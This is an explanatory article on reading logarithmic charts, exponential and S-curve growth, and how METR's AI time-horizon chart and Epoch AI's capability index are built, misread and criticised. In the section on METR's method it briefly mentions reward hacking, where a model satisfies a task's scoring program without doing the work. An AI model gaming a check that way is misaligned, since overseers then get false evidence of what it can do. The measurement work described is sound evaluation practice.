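# Explaining AI capability trends to non-specialists: logarithmic scales, growth curves and why steady progress feels sudden

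## What does a logarithmic scale do to a trend?

Charts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually have time along the bottom and some measure of AI up the side, such as a model's score on a test or the amount of computing power used to train it. Many of these charts use a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. On an ordinary scale, the same numbers make a curve that stays near the bottom for years and then climbs steeply. Both charts are accurate, but they look so different that someone who knows only one might not recognise the other.

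On an ordinary linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts added. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for multiplying by the same number, so each step might be ten times the last. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) plot Canada's count of COVID-19 cases in the spring of 2020 on both scales in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases*. On their linear chart, the gap between 0 and 2,500 cases is as tall as that between 2,500 and 5,000. On their logarithmic chart, the gap between 10 and 100 is as tall as that between 100 and 1,000, because both are tenfold increases. They call the linear version "dramatic" and the logarithmic one "tame", although both show the same data.

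### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period of time. This growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast". Savings that earn 2% a year, with the interest left in the account, grow exponentially and take about 35 years to double. The additions get bigger in proportion to the quantity itself. The University of Maryland's *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?* (2007) gives the example of a bacterial colony that starts with one cell and doubles at every step, adding one cell, then two, then four.

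The time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double is its doubling time. With it, one short formula gives the value at any moment:

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Here x0 is the starting value, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. After one doubling time, the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after two, the exponent is 2 and the quantity is four times its starting value.

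The same growth rate can be expressed in different units. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives the growth since 2020 in computing power used to train leading language models as five times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Someone who sees "5×" in one article and "5.2 months" in another could easily mistake them for two different findings.

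### One series on two axes

An invented quantity starts at 1 minute and doubles every 7 months. After 70 months, it has doubled ten times to 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. The table shows its height on a linear chart that runs from 0 to 1,024 minutes and on a logarithmic chart that runs from 1 to 1,024 minutes.

| Month | Minutes | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
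| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 4 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 35 | 32 | 3% | 50% |
| 49 | 128 | 12.5% | 70% |
| 63 | 512 | 50% | 90% |
| 70 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

On the linear axis, the curve rises by about 3% of the chart's height in the first half of the period and by half the height in the last seven months. On the logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up a tenth of the height. From month 63, the quantity doubled in seven months, as it had nine times before, but this doubling added 512 minutes, one more than the previous nine combined. So the quantity grew at the same rate as always, and it also grew more in seven months than in the five years before. The logarithmic axis makes the first fact easy to see and the second hard, and the linear axis does the reverse.

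The invented series grows at a realistic pace. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that its own measure of AI progress doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. The trend since 2024 has been faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at ten times a year, which means a doubling time of a little over three and a half months.

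The line is straight because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. In base 2, the formula above becomes log x(t) = log x0 + t/d, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. The Biology Project's *The Logarithmic Scale*, a University of Arizona tutorial, derives the same result for an exponential function with any base. Readers don't need to calculate the logarithms themselves, because a logarithmic axis is labelled in minutes but positions each label by the logarithm of its number.

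### Reading a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, the point halfway between 10 and 100 is about 32, where a person used to linear axes would guess 55. Equal distances on the axis represent equal multiplications, so each half of the step multiplies the value by about 3.16, first from 10 to 32 and then from 32 to 100. The value 55 sits roughly three-quarters of the way up. For the same reason, the gridlines for 20, 30, 40 and so on crowd together towards the top of each tenfold step, and this crowding is often the quickest way to recognise a logarithmic axis.

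The slope of a line on a logarithmic chart shows its growth rate. Two parallel lines are growing at the same rate, even if the values on one are a thousand times larger. Sevi and colleagues note that their logarithmic chart makes it easy to see that confirmed cases in Canada took just over a week to rise tenfold in mid-March 2020, which is a doubling time of a little over two days. But how steep a line looks also depends on the range of the axis. The invented series climbs from corner to corner on an axis that ends at 1,024, but only halfway up one that ends at about a million. To find the growth rate, a reader has to pick two labelled values and see how long the line takes to get from one to the other.

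A bend in a logarithmic chart's line means the growth rate has changed. If the invented series switches to a doubling time of 4 months at month 35, it reaches about 13,800 minutes by month 70 instead of 1,024. On a linear chart, both versions curve upward, and the shape of the second doesn't reveal the change at month 35. On a logarithmic chart, the line gets visibly steeper at that point. An upward bend means growth is faster than exponential, and a downward bend means it is slower, even though the quantity is still rising.

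Some trends that look explosive on a linear axis bend downward on a logarithmic one. The University of Maryland's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* (2007) works through the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, which curve upward on a linear axis much as an exponential does. But the factor between successive squares shrinks from 4 to 2.25, 1.78, 1.56 and 1.44. If it had stayed at 4, the sixth number would be 1,024 instead of 36. The Biology Project notes more generally that people can hardly tell an exponential from other rising curves by eye on a linear axis, but can tell a straight line from a bent one fairly well.

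A logarithmic axis has no zero. Each step down divides by ten, so 1 is followed by 0.1 and then 0.01, and the values never reach zero. The chart maker has to choose where the axis begins, and an AI model that solved none of its tasks cannot be plotted on it.

Finally, a logarithmic scale makes large differences look small. The Biology Project plots genome sizes from 9,750 units for HIV to 670 billion for an amoeba. On a linear axis, the amoeba flattens nearly everything else, including the human genome, into the baseline. A logarithmic axis makes it possible to tell all the organisms apart, but the tutorial warns that the real differences are much larger than they look. The amoeba's genome is almost 200 times the size of the human one, yet on an axis from a thousand to a trillion this difference takes up only a quarter of the height.

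Compression can also make a series look close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart when it is drifting away by amounts that matter. On the logarithmic chart of the invented series, a point that sits a tenth of the chart's height below the line is at half the value the trend predicts. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) raised this problem with the economic charts of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argued that technology is growing exponentially towards a radical break in history. Modis objected that Kurzweil had laid a straight band over the logarithm of US economic output that was wide enough to cover a gentle downward curve in the data. By a standard measure of misfit, on which lower is better, a curve that levels off scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250.

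### The moving "knee"

On a linear chart, an exponential curve seems to have a "knee", a point where slow growth suddenly becomes fast. Kurzweil wrote of growth turning explosive beyond it. The programmer Amit Patel objected in a blog post, *Singularity is near* (2005), that exponential curves have no knees. The apparent knee always lies near the right-hand edge of the chart, so whoever draws the chart will conclude that growth has only just taken off. The post quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson as saying that if you plot the curve again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years.

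The invented series shows why. We can define the knee as the point where the curve passes a tenth of the chart's height, though any other fraction would do. Rising from there to the top takes a tenfold increase, which is about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. The knee therefore falls at month 47 on a chart that ends at month 70, but at month 107 on a chart that ends at month 130. On the longer chart, month 47 is in what looks like the flat part, at less than a thousandth of the height. A logarithmic chart has no knee, because the line has the same slope everywhere.

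Keith Duggar, commenting on Patel's post, corrected its description of exponential curves as "scale-free". Strictly, they do have a scale, the doubling time, which is a fixed property of the growth. The date of the knee, however, depends on the frame of the chart. Another commenter suggested that people who speak of a knee may mean the point at which a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives. Such a point may well exist, but finding it requires facts about how people use the technology, which the shape of the curve doesn't show.

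### Early exponentials and early S-curves

Few things double for ever. Many kinds of growth follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off as it nears a ceiling. The commonest version is the logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write its growth rate as

y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y

where y is the quantity, y′ is how fast it is growing, L is the ceiling and k sets the pace. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1, and what remains is y′ = k · y, the equation of exponential growth. As y gets close to L the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth stops.

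The bracket makes almost no difference until late. If the invented series had a ceiling of 10,240 minutes, ten times its value at month 70, the S-curve version would be at about 931 minutes in that month instead of 1,024. On the logarithmic chart, that gap is little more than a hundredth of the height, and noise in real data would easily hide it. By month 91 the difference is clear, with the S-curve at about 4,550 minutes and the exponential at 8,192. Modis calculates that an exponential runs 15% above its matching S-curve only once the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and takes that as the point where the two can no longer be confused.

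Even that assumes the growth is logistic, which it may not be. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, and only then slow down. Those with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at the start, so even an unlimited number of perfect early measurements could not tell them apart. Early data are therefore much more useful for estimating the growth rate than the ceiling.

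Forecasters who ignore this tend to predict that growth will level off too early and too low. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) notes that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that some specialists trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues give examples of failed forecasts. For decades, people have regularly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, while production kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but the count had passed ten times that by September 2021.

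A straight line on a logarithmic chart is consistent with both a trend that will continue for years and one that is about to bend. Modis is probably right that growth in any physical quantity reaches a ceiling at some point, but we can't tell from that when the trend will bend. Modis estimates that growth after a "knee" amounts to a factor of 14 at most, but bases this on three past trends whose ceilings Modis had already fitted or assumed.

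### What AI charts put on the vertical axis

Four kinds of quantity are common on charts of AI progress. Benchmark scores give the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. They cannot exceed 100% and usually belong on a linear axis. Storytelling with Data's *Don't let your axis scales distort the story* warns that a logarithmic axis can mislead for percentages unless the data clearly grow exponentially. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. It is shown on a linear axis. Computing power is a physical quantity that anyone can count in the same units every year.

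Analysts mostly plot time horizons and computing power on logarithmic axes, for good reasons. Sevi and colleagues give three: the slope shows the growth rate, very large values no longer hide the small ones, and an exponential process appears as a straight line, which bends only if the growth rate changes. At a growth rate of five times a year, training compute increases more than 15,000-fold in six years. On a linear chart of that period, the first four years would lie in the bottom 4% of the picture.

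Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, but they are not necessarily equal in other respects, such as difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A logarithmic chart is thus useful to someone who knows how to read it. But do people without that training see a straight line on it as fast growth, slow growth, or no particular speed? And if progress is as steady as many of these lines suggest, why can its effects arrive, or seem to arrive, all at once?

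## How is the best-known chart of AI progress made, and how is it misread?

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR. It plots each AI model's time horizon at 50% success against its release date. The points rise in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argues that the chart lost precision as it became a meme. He quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff, who told Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph".

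Most misreadings of the chart come from its vertical axis, so it helps to know how METR turns a set of programming tasks into a number of hours.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The January 2026 version of METR's suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Fithian gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. Each task comes with a program that checks whether the answer is right. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, and the longest about 30 hours.

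METR then times people doing the tasks. According to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic axis. If two people took 30 minutes and 2 hours, the geometric mean would be 60 minutes and the ordinary average 75.

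METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate instead. Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR has them for only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more.

Next, the models attempt the same tasks with the help of tools. METR runs each model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacking", in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

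log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a person and p is the model's chance of completing it. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β), the task length that makes the right side zero.

Under the formula, an invented model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 23% for a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Both horizons are correct for this model, so a horizon quoted without its success rate means very little.

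Finally, METR plots the horizons against release dates and fits a straight line on the logarithmic axis to get the doubling time. Fithian points out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method doesn't build in the steady growth. Whether this trend means that capability itself is growing exponentially depends on the choice of human time as the measure.

### The doubling time since 2025

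METR's original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025), put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and introduced the seven-month doubling time. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time now depended on both the starting year and the set of tasks:

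| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days* |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*METR kept its old estimates for the models released before 2023.

Later starting years give shorter doubling times, which suggests that progress sped up, but the new tasks also give shorter doubling times for the same period. On the new tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Extrapolations depend heavily on which doubling time is used. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of 3.6 times a year, while one of 89 days means growth of 17 times.

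By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's task suite to measure well. Thompson reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February model, at more than 14 hours, while Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours. The difference is probably due to METR's correction of a modelling mistake in early March, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

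Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the suite has 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails so few of the hardest tasks, few remain that can show where its limit lies. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

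METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. Its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That rate fits a rough calculation, since going from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes about 5.6 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.6 months.

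Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The summary also gives the doubling time on the "original plot" as four months, though the headline figure in 2025 was seven. A casual reader may well see seven months, four months and 3.6 months all called "METR's doubling time" without learning that they cover different periods.

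### Common misreadings

METR explains in its FAQ that "time horizon" measures how hard a task is, based on how long it takes a person, and not how long an AI can work by itself, as the name suggests. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. A model could therefore finish a five-hour task in about an hour. Working for a long time also doesn't imply a long horizon. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could split the problems among many workers.

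Thompson's first "myth" is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. METR takes its tasks mostly from software and neighbouring fields, and picks ones that are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human timings come from contractors who are new to the problem, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

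Horizons in other fields can be far shorter. In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on those tasks. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. For some sets of tasks, the method may not work at all. Better-paid jobs in SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid programming jobs, should take longer, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and Kwa doesn't know why.

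As soon as the chart appeared, people assumed that its trend for software tasks held for every kind of task. In their critique *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accept that METR's researchers never claimed this and blame the social media posts about the researchers' paper.

Another common mistake is to treat everything below the horizon as work that AI can do reliably. Kwa warns that people can't necessarily delegate all tasks shorter than the horizon, because some are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. People can also misread the 50% as an even chance of success on every task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian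 finds the same clustering across METR's data. Repeated runs of one model on one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

This makes failure harder for users to fix. GPT-5 failed a third of these tasks on every attempt, so more attempts would not have helped with those, and a task's length doesn't show which third it belongs to. If each attempt were a fair coin flip, three attempts would give at least one success 87.5% of the time.

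METR can't simply publish a 99% horizon instead. Kwa estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

The doubling is in a model's horizon, but news reports often present it as a claim about AI as a whole. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, says AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. A model with twice the horizon isn't twice as good in general, and it doesn't automate twice as much work. Kwa points out that even if such a model needs human help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

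Even specialists sometimes describe the measure loosely. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as based on the longest task a model can complete, before explaining the actual procedure. But the invented model above, which has a horizon of one hour, would still complete nearly a quarter of four-hour tasks.

### One model's error bar

METR estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculated the interval by repeating the estimate on many random resamples of its data and keeping the middle 95% of the results. Kwa writes in his limitations note that METR intends these error bars to be taken seriously, and that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

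The table shows where the interval falls on two charts that both end at 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The linear axis starts at zero, and the logarithmic axis starts at one second.

| | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end (20 h 25 min) | 74% | 97% |
| Estimate (4 h 49 min) | 17% | 85% |
| Lower end (1 h 49 min) | 7% | 76% |

On the linear chart, the error bar takes up two-thirds of the height, and the estimate sits near the bottom of the bar. A lay reader would probably conclude that METR hardly knows the answer, or that the true value is likely to be much higher than the estimate. On the logarithmic chart, the bar takes up only a fifth of the height and the estimate is close to the bar's middle, so the same reader might think the measurement is fairly precise. These are guesses based on the shape of the charts, not on an experiment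 with readers.

The linear chart would also make METR's measurements seem to have become far less precise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original interval, from 28 to 94 minutes, takes up 4% of the linear axis, and the bar for Opus 4.5 is about 17 times as long. On the logarithmic axis, it is twice as long. The uncertainty did grow proportionally, but much less than it appears to on the linear chart.

The upper end of the interval is 11 times the lower end, which is about three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at seven months per doubling. Neither picture makes this obvious. Kwa concludes that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

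Adding more long tasks made the estimates more precise for a while. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to 170–729 minutes. But newer models soon approached the upper limit of what the suite could measure, and Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

METR knows each model's horizon only poorly, but it can still estimate the growth rate because the horizons range from a few seconds to many hours. Over a range of several thousandfold, an error of two or three times hardly changes the slope. If every horizon were 2.3 times too long, correcting them would move the whole line down without tilting it. At a doubling time of seven months, each milestone would then come about eight months later.

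*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, supports this. It accounts for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people shifted individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves those attempts out because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

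Errors that get larger as tasks get longer are more worrying, because they would change the slope of the trend line. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, though only METR has the data to check this.

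### The critics

In May 2026 the Mythos measurement set off alarm on social media. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low and arbitrary bar. Marcus considers reliability the central problem with today's AI, which a chart of 50% success doesn't address. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that this is true only at 50%, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

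In its published answer, METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. On a logarithmic chart, the 80% line runs roughly parallel to the 50% line and lower down, so models reach each length of task later. For the invented model, the two horizons differ by a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings, which would be a delay of about eight months at the recent pace. So Marcus's argument is strong on what people can entrust to AI today but weaker on how fast AI is improving. But as Kwa acknowledges, the 80% horizon isn't fully independent evidence for METR's answer, because METR reads both values off the same two-parameter curve.

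Marcus also accuses enthusiasts of the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling every four months until college. METR has seen no sign of a levelling-off, and doesn't fit an S-curve to the data because the ceiling is hard to estimate early on. The trend hadn't slowed by November, six months after Marcus wrote, but that doesn't refute his point, since growth can continue for some time before it slows.

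The axis itself is easy to misread. METR's data forms a "hockey stick" on a linear axis, but a commenter on Marcus's post has this backwards, claiming that linear progress looks exponential on a logarithmic scale and that a linear axis would show steady gains.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are too tidy. METR's researchers rated the original study's tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. On the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Transformer argues that this should have been METR's main result, and that the study would then have had much less impact.

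METR concedes much of this. It describes its tasks as "much cleaner" than real work and reports that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Kwa adds that AI companies can train on any task that can be scored automatically, so tests of this kind will tend to overstate the models' ability. But the 30% figure is for models from early 2025, the best of which had horizons of about an hour. It measures the gap at that time, so it can't show whether success is growing more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

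In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) presents newer evidence from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does their own staff's work. Naam compares these data with the METR-style horizons that forecasters extrapolate from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. In another comparison, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most advanced models on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That would put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

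Critics have reasonably objected to Naam's use of the ECI. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from a general index, and it is above the 16 hours at which METR's own measurements became unreliable. Part of the gap could come from the conversion, but it is hard to believe that all of it does, since the gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings.

The objection about impossible tasks may matter more. Real work includes requests that nobody could fulfil as written, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Counting these as failures lowers the measured horizon however good the model is. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% overall, a model must then complete 94% of the possible ones, and the invented model's 80% horizon drops from 12 minutes to under two and a half. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. But a company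 that wants to know how much of its work AI can take over has to account for those requests too.

The difference in level fits METR's earlier warning that horizons across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude. Naam's claim about growth is a greater challenge to the forecasts. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continued, the gap between tidy tests and real work would keep widening, and no fixed correction to the forecasts would be enough. But the evidence covers only four months, barely more than one doubling at METR's recent pace. It also leaves out Anthropic, which some of Naam's critics suggest may be far ahead. Naam responds by calling on Anthropic to be more open, noting that when METR examined its internal data in November, the company made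 METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report.

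## Is AI capability growing exponentially, or does the axis decide?

AI progress can look steady on one chart and explosive on another, even when both show the same models. On a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score rises in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI puts the slope at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. On a linear chart of METR's time horizons, the same period appears as a curve that gets steeper and steeper.

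The two charts are more consistent than they look. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, only a little slower than METR's estimates for recent models. Because adding a fixed number of ECI points corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor, the ECI behaves much like the logarithm of the horizon. This leaves open whether capability is proportional to the horizon, to its logarithm, or to neither.

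### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but the winner could have finished a second or a minute ahead. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit means the same difference everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so we can say one thing is twice as long or as heavy as another.

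Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30 on some test. If the scale is only ordinal, any other numbers in the same order describe the models equally well. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots gives about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and it seems to slow down. To call progress "accelerating", we need an interval scale, which rules out both changes. It allows only conversions like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which turns 10, 20 and 30 into 50, 68 and 86 and keeps the gaps equal.

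Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes ratios, since 10°C and 20°C become 50°F and 68°F, and 68 isn't twice 50. "Ten times better" therefore needs a ratio scale. A model that scores 20% on a benchmark has given twice as many right answers as a model that scores 10%, but it doesn't necessarily have twice the ability, because the additional questions might be far harder than all the earlier ones, or hardly harder at all.

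### Where the ECI gets its units

Models eventually reach the top of any single benchmark, so Epoch AI stitches 41 of them together, comparing their difficulty through models that have taken several. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit a large table of scores, then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

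Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. It writes that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Which jumps count as equal depends on the curve σ. With α set to 1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each worth one unit of capability. Other S-shaped curves space the units differently. The table counts the rise from 50% to 73% as one unit on each curve.

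| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.80 | 1.21 |

If models took one of these steps each year, the same scores would show steady progress on the logistic curve, slowing progress on the normal curve and accelerating progress on the Gompertz curve. But the effect is modest, and harder benchmarks usually replace easy ones before models reach the flat end of the curve, so the choice of σ probably can't turn the ECI's straight line into explosive growth.

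A harder problem is that even a perfect interval scale for answering benchmark questions would measure only that skill. Equal steps on the scale could make small or large differences to what a model can do on other tasks. IQ points are likewise evenly spaced by convention, but nobody has shown that a 15-point difference means the same amount of extra intelligence at every level.

### Does twice the horizon mean twice the capability?

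The time horizon seems to avoid these problems. Minutes have a true zero, and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, so the horizon is a ratio scale for task length. It has grown exponentially, but people disagree about whether capability has grown with it.

One reason to doubt that AI capability is growing exponentially is that the share of METR's tasks a model completes contains nearly the same information as its time horizon. The horizon roughly doubles for every extra 6% of the tasks that a model completes. This is because the tasks range in length from two seconds to 30 hours, which is just under 16 doublings, so if they are spread about evenly, each doubling contains around 6% of them. The share that the best models complete has risen fairly steadily, and faster since 2024. METR's data are therefore consistent with both horizons doubling every few months and models solving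 a similar number of extra tasks each year.

The exponential trend is still a real finding. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates horizons. It also timed people separately, so it could have found that models' success had little to do with how long people took. The trend also holds when analysts replace METR's logistic curve with other shapes. But the time people need may itself rise exponentially with difficulty, so that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time. METR found that contractors took around ten times as long as its own engineers on the same tasks from METR's code, though few people would call the engineers ten times as capable.

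Treating the horizon as proportional to capability also leads to the strange conclusion that one update to one product added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 is 5 points ahead of Opus 4.5, about a sixth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

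The individual figures are very uncertain, and at the 80% success rate the same step is only about 40% of everything before it. But the problem would remain even with better measurements, because every full doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Anyone who equates horizon with capability will eventually have to say that some minor release added as much capability as all earlier progress combined.

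The best argument for the linear chart is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a two-hour task may cost twice as much as a one-hour task. This works for the price of a single task, but it doesn't extend easily to the value of a model, which depends on how many tasks of each length an employer has, how often the model fails and how long people spend checking its work. In 2025 and early 2026, the horizon grew about fivefold, from about one hour to five. Productivity in METR's studies of software engineers changed far less over that period, from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, though the gain comes with many caveats.

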